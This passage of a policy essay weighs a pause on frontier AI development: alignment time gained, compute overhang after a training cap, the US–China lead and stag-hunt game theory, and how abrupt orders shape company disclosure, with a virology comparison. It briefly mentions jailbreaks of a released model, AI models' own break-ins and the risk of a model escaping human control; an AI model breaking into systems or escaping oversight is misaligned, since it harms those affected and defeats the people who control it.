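| The same, with half as much money again | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 68% | 5.7 |
| Small losses, 30% more funding | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 99% | 7.0 |

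Even small losses use up nearly all of the margin, so one ordinary setback is then enough to make the pause too short. A 50% increase in funding does not make up for researchers losing the best models, and at a pace of 45% the pause would have to last six years and eight months.

Funding would be a particular problem under an executive halt, because the order would bring no new money from Congress and most alignment research would still depend on the developers. If the order stopped only training, developers would keep their income from existing products and have spare chips for safety experiments. If it also stopped sales, they would lose the income that pays for their alignment teams. It is harder to predict how many researchers would leave, which would depend partly on whether they thought the order was fair and likely to last.

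Automating research could matter more than any of this. If existing models, running on chips that companies no longer needed for training during a pause, doubled the present pace, researchers could do the missing three years of work in 18 months. Belrose's side can argue that if stronger models doubled the average pace over the next three years of normal development, researchers would finish in time without a pause. But the most useful of those models would arrive last, leaving the least time to check their work.

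The value of a pause also depends on how difficult alignment is, which nobody knows. In this example, a four-year pause makes the difference only if alignment needs between three and seven years of work. If it needs less, no pause is necessary, and if it needs more, four extra years aren't enough even if research continues at its full present pace. Barnett and Scher think alignment may take decades, which would require a much longer halt, while someone who shares Belrose's optimism would see no need for one.

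All of these figures are based on three years of normal development remaining after the pause. If better chips and methods developed during the pause shortened that to two years, researchers would have to work at 100% of their present pace throughout the pause, with no allowance for lost staff, money or models.

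## Would AI capabilities jump when the pause ended?

Capabilities would probably jump if a government suddenly lifted a cap on training that had lasted a long time. But developers would also keep making stronger models during the pause if the cap stayed fixed, and this could be the bigger problem.

### What builds up during a pause

A model's capability depends on how many operations go into training it and on how well the training methods use them. Researchers combine these in a quantity called effective compute:

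**effective compute = operations × algorithmic efficiency**

If a new method halves the operations needed for a given result, every training run can achieve what used to take twice as many operations. A cap on the size of training runs doesn't stop researchers from looking for better methods or factories from making more chips.

Suppose a government forbids training runs above 10^26 operations for three years, and efficiency improves sixfold a year. By the end, a run of the permitted size can achieve what would have taken 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times as many operations on the first day. If efficiency improves only 1.5-fold a year, the multiple is about 3.4. If the hardware available for one run also grows threefold a year, developers can use 27 times as many operations when the cap ends as before it began.

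Developers can use a better method as soon as they have it, so the 216-fold gain comes gradually during the pause. Only the 27-fold gain from hardware is delayed until the end. The government could offset the gain from better methods by lowering the cap every year, but then both gains would be delayed, and effective compute could rise 5,832-fold when the cap ended.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the source of the sixfold estimate, uses a statistical model in which each doubling of training compute adds the same amount of capability, so a model with 27 times the effective compute is not 27 times as capable. Without a cap, effective compute in the sixfold example would grow 18-fold a year (3 × 6), which makes the 27-fold jump worth about 14 months of normal progress. The cap in that example slows progress to 62% of its normal speed. In the 1.5-fold example, the cap slows progress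 to 27% of its normal speed, and the jump afterwards is worth more than two years of normal progress. A cap that slows progress more therefore leaves a bigger jump, measured in years of normal progress.

In both examples, developers end up no further ahead than they would have been without a cap. The jump is dangerous because it is sudden. Nora Belrose thought that almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI came from such jumps, since they would leave researchers little time to correct mistakes.

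A jump also takes away much of the time a pause was supposed to add. The earlier example of alignment research assumed that all three years of normal development would remain after a four-year pause. Under a fixed cap with sixfold gains, capabilities advance by about two and a half years' worth of normal development during the pause, and by another year and a half's worth once developers can train at full size. Dangerous systems then arrive soon after the pause ends. Researchers get a little over four years in total instead of seven, and they would have had three without a pause.

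### How fast methods and hardware improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate of sixfold, and an estimate of ninefold (range 3 to 40) for the models with the most efficient methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several lower estimates.

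| What researchers measured | Gain per year | Gain after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for a given capability, central estimate | 6× | 216× |
| The same, for models with the most efficient methods | 9× | 729× |
| Price of running open-weight models at a fixed test score, with hardware gains removed | 3.2× | 33× |
| Pre-training compute for language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 20× |
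| Training compute for image recognition | 2.5× | 16× |

Sixfold is on the high side but not extreme. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates as high as 60-fold a year. A rate of 1.5-fold is close to the bottom of the plausible range, since the 90% confidence interval for the price-based estimate starts at 1.54. Some of the lower figures also rely on data from before AI could do much of the research itself, so they may be too low for 2026.

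Threefold annual growth in hardware looks reasonable. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) cites forecasts that the world's AI compute will grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, or roughly 2.5-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown faster, about fivefold a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate, it would grow 125-fold in three years.

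Methods might improve more slowly under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that improvements in methods help large runs much more than small ones. An earlier estimate put the total gain over a decade at 22,000-fold. For runs of 10^16 operations, which are tiny by current standards, the gain may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware over the same length of time.

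In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) considers what happens when AI speeds up research but compute stays roughly constant, much as it would under a cap. He agrees that gains would be smaller but expects the effect to be minor, because he guesses that companies compare each model with a fairly recent one, and compute doesn't grow much in between. In his invented example, the yearly gain falls from about 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. Even this matters somewhat over three years, as the total gain drops from 37-fold to 16-fold.

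Methods that work best at large scale would also add to the jump. In another made-up example from Davidson, a design called mixture of experts improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. Researchers might invent something similar under a low cap and get most of the benefit only after the cap ended.

### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

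President Biden's 2023 AI order set its main reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, more than any known model had used. Most of the Claude models of 2026 stayed below that threshold, and Kaplan disclosed that some of these advanced the frontier. A cap at that level would have permitted all the models below it, although they are far stronger than any model from 2023.

Anthropic's count of operations includes post-training, according to a clarification that backslashN cites, so the company was not simply moving work to an uncounted stage. Plan A, a proposed international agreement, would let researchers publish better methods because inspectors would monitor every cluster big enough to use them dangerously. But if frontier models need so little compute, backslashN notes, smaller, unmonitored clusters may become dangerous much sooner than expected under the plan. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter,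 guesses that the models below the threshold are Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0, so Mythos and Fable might still exceed it.

To keep the strongest permitted model at the same level, a government would have to divide the threshold by the gain in efficiency every year. With sixfold gains, a threshold of 10^26 operations would fall to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 4.6 × 10^23 after three. An H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, can sustain roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training. A developer would need about 29,000 of them running for 100 days to reach the original threshold, but only about 130 to reach the one three years later. If efficiency grew 2.7-fold a year instead, the developer would need about 1,500 chips to reach the threshold after three years.

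Inspectors can easily find a data centre with 29,000 chips, but a cluster of 130 would fit in a university basement. Developers might also learn to use several small clusters together for one large training run. Barnett warns that if progress continued for long enough, a single consumer graphics card might be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and limits on compute would then probably be unworkable.

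A limit on results would avoid this problem. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A more efficient training method lowers perplexity, so it brings a developer closer to the limit even if the training run is no bigger. But perplexity covers only pre-training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores in OpenAI's data, although OpenAI made great progress through post-training in the almost three years between them. A perplexity limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might therefore have permitted GPT-5.2. Such a limit would work better alongside a compute limit and tests of the finished model than on its own.

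### Stopping chip production or research as well

The size of the jump depends on what else stops during the pause. The table shows how much effective compute would grow over three years if efficiency improved sixfold a year, with figures for 1.5-fold a year in brackets. In scenarios where chip production continues, hardware grows threefold a year.

| What the government stops | Growth during the pause | Jump at the end |
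|---|---|---|
| Training runs above a fixed size | 216× (3.4×) | 27× |
| The same, plus chip production | 216× (3.4×) | None |
| The same, plus capability research but not chip production | None | 27× |
| The same, plus chip production and capability research | None | None |
| Only training runs, with a cap that falls as methods improve | None | 5,832× (91×) |

Stopping chip production would remove most of the jump, but a US president couldn't do this alone, because the most advanced factories are mainly in Taiwan. Verified limits on chips would need an international agreement. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis think that a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips, if it started early enough, might delay dangerous AI by decades even without limits on research. That is hard to reconcile with sixfold yearly gains in efficiency, which after five years would let the existing chips do as much as 7,776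 times their number could do today. Their view is more plausible if progress in methods slows sharply once the supply of chips stops growing.

Barnett also thinks any pause longer than a few months would probably require some restriction on research. A publication ban would probably fail in an American court, so the practical option is to limit the compute researchers use for experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula to show how much experiments might matter:

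**software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45**

If a government cut research compute by 90% and labour stayed the same, software would progress at about 35% of its former speed. A sixfold annual gain would become 1.9-fold, and the total gain over three years would fall from 216-fold to about 7-fold. But labour can include AI systems, and if existing models multiplied research labour by ten, they would more than offset the cut.

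The exponents are only a modelling choice, and past discoveries make a compute limit look weaker. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two strong models of 2024. Half could have come from researchers who had only eight H100s, or who used no more operations than it took to train GPT-2 in 2019. A few discoveries account for most of the benefit, so half of the improvements may not provide half of it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the gain it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design to the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. The transformer also suggests that a compute limit would be weaker, because the Google team that introduced it in 2017 trained it on eight chips in a few days.

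Researchers needed large runs to learn how valuable the transformer was, and the compute required for improvements that used significant resources has doubled every year. A limit on experiments would therefore probably slow progress a lot without stopping it. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting all the compute that companies use to improve capabilities, and counting doubtful cases as capability work. It exempts some safety research so that companies can still use their remaining chips for it. Its definition treats work that needs little compute as negligible, but Barnett's catalogue gives some reason to doubt that.

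This complicates the earlier argument for letting alignment researchers use existing models however they like, because other researchers can use the same models to find better training methods. If chip production continues, those researchers can also run more copies of the models every year. The government would have to limit compute for capability experiments or accept that the best permitted models would keep improving.

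### Would the jump be smaller in practice?

A cap on training might reduce demand for chips, and chipmakers would then invest less in new factories. If hardware grew 1.5-fold a year during the pause, the jump after three years would be about 3.4-fold rather than 27-fold. Demand would fall much further if the government banned existing products as well as new training. If those products stayed on sale, companies would still need chips to serve customers and could later use many of the same chips for training.

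Developers also couldn't use a 27-fold increase immediately. They would have to build or connect large enough clusters, and might try some intermediate-sized training runs first, because a failed large run would waste a lot of money. But competition would push them to skip intermediate runs, especially if foreign developers had been catching up.

A government could instead raise the limit in stages. Suppose it lets the cap grow threefold a year after the pause, matching the growth in hardware. With sixfold gains in efficiency, effective compute then grows 18-fold a year, as it did before the pause, so there is no jump. But the limit stays 27 times below what the hardware allows, and the government has to enforce it indefinitely. To remove the limit eventually, the government would have to raise it faster than hardware improves. Tripling it every six months would close the gap in three years,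 but effective compute would grow 54-fold a year in the meantime. Staged release makes a jump less sudden, and the government could require developers to pass a safety test before each increase.

Lifting the pause in stages requires a government that is still in control when the pause ends. An executive halt may end all at once, on the day a court strikes it down or a new president revokes it. But a halt that collapses early has less time to build an overhang. If hardware grows threefold a year, a six-month halt produces a jump of only about 1.7-fold. The worst case is an order that survives for several years and then ends abruptly.

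### Would investors come back?

Some people fear that AI progress would stay slow after a pause. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress is driven by Moore's law (the steady improvement of computer chips) and rapidly growing investment. Investment depends on momentum, debt prices and market sentiment. If a pause broke that momentum, it would be difficult to restart, and only Moore's law would still drive progress. On this view, a pause that its supporters imagine as temporary would probably lead to an AI winter, a long period of low funding and slow progress.

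Investors abandoned AI in the 1970s, and again from the late 1980s, because the technology had disappointed them. A pause would come when AI was already profitable for some companies and capable enough to frighten governments, so investors would have a much better reason to return. Katja Grace, who studies the risks of advanced AI, considers the chance of AI development stopping for an extremely long time low. *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) compares the fear of such a stop to a person on fire not wanting anyone to put it out in case they can never get warm again. This is a quickly written opinion, not a forecast based on data, but it identifies a weakness in wolajacy's argument, which needs investors to stay away even after the government lets them back in.

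wolajacy's list also leaves out better methods. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that these matter a great deal, since Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with training runs of a size that regulators had anticipated in 2023. Investment pays for researchers and experiments too, so progress in methods would slow if the money left. Suppose it slowed to 1.5-fold a year while hardware improved only at the pace of Moore's law, about 1.4-fold. Effective compute would still roughly double every year. On a logarithmic scale that is about a quarter of the speed in the sixfold example, which would be a severe slowdown but not a stop.

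The argument is stronger for a halt with no clear end. Investors can plan around a two-year cap if companies keep selling existing products, but they have little reason to finance a new data centre if nobody knows what evidence would allow developers to use it for training. A halt that lasted until researchers solved alignment, with no agreed test for whether they had, could well drive away much of the investment.

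Investor flight and a large hardware overhang are also unlikely to happen together. If investors leave, companies buy fewer chips, leaving less unused hardware when the pause ends. If investors stay, the stock of hardware keeps growing, but there is no AI winter. An opponent of a pause can reasonably be unsure which will happen, but shouldn't count the full harm of both. A government designing a pause faces the same trade-off. A firm end date would help to keep investors, but they would then pay for the chips that make the jump larger.

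## Would a halt in one country hand the lead to less careful developers?

A complete two-year stop in the United States could well hand the lead to Chinese developers, but a stop of a few months probably wouldn't, because the US lead over China has averaged about seven months. Carlsmith distinguishes between "burning a lead", which means slowing down only as much as the lead allows, and dropping out of the race, which means stopping even though others will get ahead. A US halt of up to about seven months would burn the lead, but a two-year halt would mean dropping out unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

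The danger from relocation (L in the earlier inequality) therefore depends on how long the halt lasts, how fast developers elsewhere advance without an American leader to follow, and whether those developers really are less careful.

### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of capabilities. On this index, American developers made every frontier model between 2023 and the end of 2025, and Chinese models reached the same level an average of seven months later. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

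More recent evidence is mixed. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts compared US and Chinese models' test scores and found a gap of 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%. These percentages are hard to convert into months because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test.

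Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, after several American companies released new models (ABC News, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026). In late November, Ahmed reported that the gap might grow to as much as nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026). Seven months is still a reasonable central estimate, and anything from four to nine is plausible.

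Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report with the same figure for Chinese open-weight models. During a US halt, a foreign company that had never trained a large model could start from these weights and be only a few months behind.

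### Would followers keep up their pace alone?

Chinese developers have advanced at roughly the same pace as American ones since 2023, but they had an American leader to learn from. In September 2024, for example, OpenAI's o1 showed that a model could solve harder problems by reasoning at length before answering. OpenAI kept the method secret, yet the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later. Knowing which approach works saves a follower a lot of effort, even without the details.

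Followers can also train their models on the outputs of a leader's model, which is called distillation. ABC News reports that the US government accuses Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation". Distillation mainly helps a developer reach the level of the model it copies and is much less useful for going further. If a US halt left existing products on sale, Chinese developers could keep copying them until they caught up, but would then have to rely much more on their own research.

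Chinese companies can clearly do some of that research. In June, GLM-5.2, from China's Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, which is hard to explain by copying alone. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts also think Chinese companies take a leaner approach than American ones, which rely on plentiful chips.

Nobody has measured how fast Chinese developers would advance if American ones stopped, so the table below uses three invented paces. It assumes the US starts seven months ahead, and all leads are in months of normal progress. The last column uses the earlier example of a fixed cap on training compute, under which better methods let American developers continue at 62% of their normal speed.

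| Chinese pace during the halt | After a complete two-year US stop | After a two-year US cap |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | China 17 months ahead | China 2 months ahead |
| Half | China 5 months ahead | US 10 months ahead |
| A quarter | US 1 month ahead | US 16 months ahead |

After a complete stop, China ends up ahead if its developers keep more than about 29% of their present pace. I expect them to, because that threshold is low.

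The same assumptions determine how long a halt delays dangerous systems. If Chinese developers keep their full pace, they reach any given level of capability seven months after Americans would have, so a two-year American halt delays dangerous systems by only seven months. The delay is 19 months if they slow to half pace and the full 24 if they slow to a quarter. These figures assume that everyone returns to normal speed afterwards, and they ignore any jump. A unilateral halt therefore works best if followers depend heavily on the leader; otherwise the United States gives up its lead for a short delay.

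### What would move abroad?

Money and engineers can leave a country within weeks, but they are of little use without chips. According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt centre is 12 months. A company facing a two-year halt could build abroad and still have a year or more to train there. In a six-month halt, it would barely finish building before it could resume work at home.

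Legal doubt reduces this danger somewhat. A developer that expects a court to lift the order within months has little reason to move.

The risk also depends on where developers go. Google DeepMind already has its headquarters in London, and many researchers who left the United States would probably prefer Britain, Canada or France to China. Moving to Britain, the home of AISI, doesn't make a laboratory less careful. A country that attracted developers by promising not to regulate them would be worse. The US could refuse to license chip exports to such a country, and the Commerce Department is already tightening its export controls. In November it further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres elsewhere, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

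It is harder to say whether Chinese developers are less careful. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September about hacking with AI and named Claude and GPT as examples, but he was also worried about threats to China's political and ideological security. A government can take those threats seriously and still pay little attention to the risk that a model escapes human control.

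Carlsmith raises a different concern, that an authoritarian state might successfully control its AI and use it to gain permanent military and economic dominance. He thinks people in AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off. Such permanent rule could also count as an existential catastrophe, so a US halt might reduce one existential risk while increasing another.

### An order that stops only one company

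The relocation argument also applies to competition between American companies. Critics of the June 2026 directive said it had slowed the developer most concerned with safety. They had hoped that a careful company would get well ahead and use its lead for safety work, much as in the surgical pause described earlier. If the government stops only that company, its competitors can catch up.

A halt of this kind also gains very little time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, so OpenAI would probably have reached the next level of capability at around the same time even if Anthropic had stopped for two years.

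The premise that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals is only partly convincing. Its warnings about Mythos and its published account of its own models' break-ins are good evidence of openness, but not of safety. METR found one of Anthropic's risk assessments poorly supported, and the company took months to notice a break-in.

There is even less evidence that Anthropic would have used a lead to slow down. In September, Dario Amodei called for companies to slow down together and said that voluntary action by one company would not be enough. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. David Sacks replied that any company frightened by its own unreleased models was free to slow down, and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". That would be a fair challenge to a company with a long lead,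 but competitors are so close that a company that slowed down alone would soon fall behind while the others carried on.

The critics' better argument, which doesn't depend on Anthropic's intentions, is that orders based mainly on what companies disclose will tend to fall on those that disclose most, whether or not they have the most dangerous models. A single threshold for every developer would largely avoid this problem too.

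### When does racing make sense?

People often describe competition over AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. Carlsmith argues that it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone.

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to pause AI development or race ahead, without knowing what the other will do. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for us. The other country's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

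| | They pause | They race |
|---|---|---|
| **We pause** | 4 | 0 |
| **We race** | 3 | 2 |

If the other country pauses, we do better by pausing too, for a payoff of 4 rather than 3, but if it races, we do better by racing. This is a stag hunt, because both countries can settle on pausing or both on racing, and neither then gains by changing course alone.

Let q be the chance that the other country pauses. Pausing is worth 4q to us on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Pausing is therefore better if

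**4q > 2 + q, which means q > 2/3**

If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 2 + 3q, and pausing would be better only if q were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Racing is therefore better for us whatever we expect the other country to do. Its leaders reason the same way, so both countries race and get 2, although both could have had 4 by pausing.

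### Would the winner be safe?

How much a country gains by racing while its rival pauses depends mostly on how dangerous its own AI would be. In Carlsmith's example, humanity has a 50% chance of extinction if one country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If that country races while its rival pauses, it raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%.

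We can extend the example by giving extinction a value of 0 and a surviving world that we lead a value of 1. Racing alone then has an expected value of 0.5. Pausing together gives a 90% chance of a surviving world in which neither country dominates. Racing is better only if we value that shared world at less than about 56% of one we lead. Some people may prefer national leadership by that much, but it is a strong preference.

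If the winner's risk were only 5%, and the risk with neither side rushing were 1%, we would race unless we valued the shared world at more than about 96% of the value of a world we led. So two governments can agree about the game's logic and still make opposite choices because they disagree about alignment.

The winner might also face an attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers whether other countries would start a war to stop the United States from gaining overwhelming power through AI. The researchers it cites disagree widely about how likely this is.

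The claim that AI would be dangerous no matter who wins the race is a strong argument for pausing together, but a much weaker one for pausing alone. If a competitor keeps racing, humanity still faces the danger from the competitor's AI, which in Carlsmith's example is slightly greater than the danger from the pausing side's own AI. Pausing alone helps only by delaying that danger.

### What Washington and Beijing say

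President Trump has publicly favoured racing. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in September, a day after Amodei had called for a slowdown. He also called the danger a hoax and said robots would not take over the world. Someone with these beliefs would see little danger in winning and would place a very high value on being the only country racing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported.

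China's government has not said it would pause. In Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responds to calls for a slowdown by criticising fear-mongering and "vicious competition" and asking all parties to develop AI openly and inclusively. China's leaders want faster AI development and technological self-reliance, but also a global framework for controlling the risks. Chen has called for China to speed up its own system for managing AI security risks.

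The US and Chinese governments have managed some cooperation on AI. After a summit in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). According to Bessent, when the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the dispute over AI chips unresolved.

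None of these agreements limits model training. They are weak evidence that China might pause under some conditions, and nowhere near enough to put the chance of a pause above two-thirds.

### Using chips to make a solo pause safer

The United States could improve its position by reducing what it would lose by pausing alone. If pausing alone is worth 1 instead of 0 in the first version of the game, the United States needs only a 50% chance that the other country pauses, rather than two-thirds, to justify pausing.

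Control over chips is the most obvious way to do this. The most advanced ones depend on a few companies, including ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Bessent said that the best chip China could buy with a licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that China's own technology was probably many years behind. (As a member of the government that imposed the controls, he has an interest in saying that they work.)

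Carlsmith estimates how long a leader that paused would keep such an advantage. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, a developer with 10% of the leader's compute catches up in a little over two years, and one with 1% catches up in about four and a half years. With the sixfold yearly gains used earlier, these times fall to about 15 months and just over two and a half years. Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause. Even so, relying on chip controls to protect the US lead through a two-year halt would be risky.

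The export controls might also weaken during the halt. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s and are trying to build their own supply. A halt to American training would cost chipmakers some of their largest orders, giving them a strong reason to lobby for more sales abroad.

### Could a unilateral halt persuade China to join?

The earlier calculation assumed that the two countries chose at the same time. If the US stops first and China can see that it has, China gets 4 for pausing and 3 for racing in the stag hunt, so it pauses. In the prisoner's dilemma, it gets 5 for racing, so it races.

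The US may not know which of these games China thinks it is playing. Let r be the chance that China sees a stag hunt. If the US stops first, it gets 4 if China stops too and 0 if China doesn't, or 4r on average. If the US races, China races too and the US gets 2. So stopping first is better if r is greater than one half. This condition is easier to meet than the two-thirds condition because a visible halt can change what China does.

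However, China would have to believe the halt was real. Patell and Guest study the related problem of how the US could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A promise is more credible if making it requires giving something up, and halting the country's most valuable industry would mean giving up a great deal. But Patell and Guest also point out that leaders and their aims change. An order that the next president can revoke is a weak assurance, even if the current president is sincere.

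China might also suspect that military work was continuing. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the capabilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power. Beijing would probably not take seriously a halt that covered companies but exempted the Pentagon.

Chip controls make a US invitation to cooperate harder for China to believe. In his September essay, Amodei said that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). But he also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres. Beijing called the plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Beijing was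 reacting to a company executive's essay, so this doesn't show how it would respond to an actual halt. Still, the US would be asking China to cooperate while trying to keep it behind. The US might be more persuasive if it said in advance which controls it would relax once China had paused and allowed checks.

Carlsmith warns that assuming the other side will race can be self-fulfilling, and testing that assumption with a short halt would take relatively little time. Suppose the US stopped for three months and offered to continue if China joined. If China refused and kept its full pace, a seven-month US lead would shrink to four months, but a four-month lead would shrink to one, so the US would need a good estimate of its lead before it tried.

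## How would sudden government orders change research culture?

Sudden orders would probably make AI researchers work harder to avoid the next order, and some of that effort would reduce safety. The June 2026 suspension was too short to change the field's habits, so the best evidence comes from virology, where the US government abruptly stopped funding some experiments in 2014 and again in 2025.

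### What developers disclose

A company that finds a danger in its own model has to decide whether to tell anyone. Suppose that disclosure leads to a ban with probability b, and that the ban costs the company K. If the company stays silent, the danger comes out anyway with probability d, and the company then loses K plus a penalty F for hiding it. Silence is the cheaper choice if

**b × K > d × (K + F)**

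If a company has a 30% chance of a ban after disclosing a dangerous finding and a 10% chance of being discovered after staying silent (both figures are invented), it can expect to lose less by staying silent unless the penalty for hiding is more than twice the loss from a ban. If officials are unpredictable, the company can't tell which findings are safe to report, so it has to assume a higher chance of a ban after disclosure. It also has a reason to test less, because if it never finds a danger, it has nothing to report that could get it into trouble.

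The events of June would worry any company doing this calculation. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, its staff, the US government, AISI and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. At the launch, Anthropic said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Three days later, the government cut off access to the model over a much narrower jailbreak.

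But Anthropic continued to disclose risks. It published its risk report in August and has since described break-ins by its own models in detail. This is decent evidence against a general decline in disclosure, although Anthropic may be atypical because it has built its reputation on warning people about AI. The idea that other companies would disclose less is still conjecture, and it would be hard to confirm because outsiders never see the reports a company decides not to write.

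### Who can work on the models

The effect on foreign staff is better documented. From 12 June, Anthropic's foreign employees needed a licence to use the two models unless they were permanent residents. The government lifted that requirement two weeks later. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* contradicts its own headline by reporting that the scientist, Andrej Karpathy, has a green card and so counted as a "US person".

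The order also affected people outside the company. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), a statement by a group of security researchers, points out that many independent and open-source developers use AI coding agents to fix flaws before attackers exploit them, and that many of these developers are not US citizens.

For a researcher on a work visa, two weeks without the best model is a nuisance. If it happened again, the researcher might choose to work in London instead, but any claim that people have moved or that companies have begun to prefer American applicants is conjecture. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider nationality checks. With these checks, a company could obey the next order without switching a model off for everyone. That would be good for its customers, but it would also make it much easier for the government to exclude foreign researchers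 for months.

### Secrecy and compliance

The June order applied to models that outsiders could test. Nobody outside a company can jailbreak a model that only its own staff use, so a developer that fears sudden orders could release models later, to fewer people, and share less with independent evaluators. The First Amendment probably stops the government from banning most AI papers, but companies can still choose not to publish them. Events in June provide almost no evidence on whether developers would become more secretive. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at first, but only because the government asked it to.

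There is more evidence that compliance can replace judgement about risk. Anthropic thought Amazon's finding was minor but still trained a classifier to block that one technique, because that was the way to get its models back. The time might have been better spent on a danger its researchers considered serious. It is conjecture whether such habits would spread through the industry, but something similar has already happened in virology.

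### The 2014 pause on virus research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The controversial kind makes a virus deadlier or more contagious to learn what might evolve in nature. In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, so that it spread through the air between ferrets. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reports that in January 2012 the lead scientists and 37 colleagues responded to the public alarm by agreeing to stop such work for 60 days, a pause that ended up lasting a year.

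In 2014 US government laboratories mishandled anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu culture with H5N1. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function work, but on 17 October the White House announced a halt to new federal funding for projects "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. The announcement (U.S. government, 2014) allowed exceptions for research urgently needed for public health or national security, asked scientists with existing grants or private money to stop voluntarily, and aimed to finish a new policy in less than a year.

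Researchers complained within days. KBIA's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) reports that some received stop-work letters from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research. Kanta Subbarao, a government biologist, wanted to develop a form of MERS that made mice ill, because nobody had a rodent model for testing drugs against it. She had to stop during an outbreak. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher, said her letter covered projects that included tracking circulating flu viruses, although the policy generally exempted work on natural viruses.

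The wording caused much of the trouble. Viruses mutate constantly, and the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall asked how much deliberate mutation would be "reasonably anticipated" to make a virus more dangerous. Officials planned to decide this grant by grant, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the two H5N1 teams, was willing to comply but didn't know which of his projects the pause covered.

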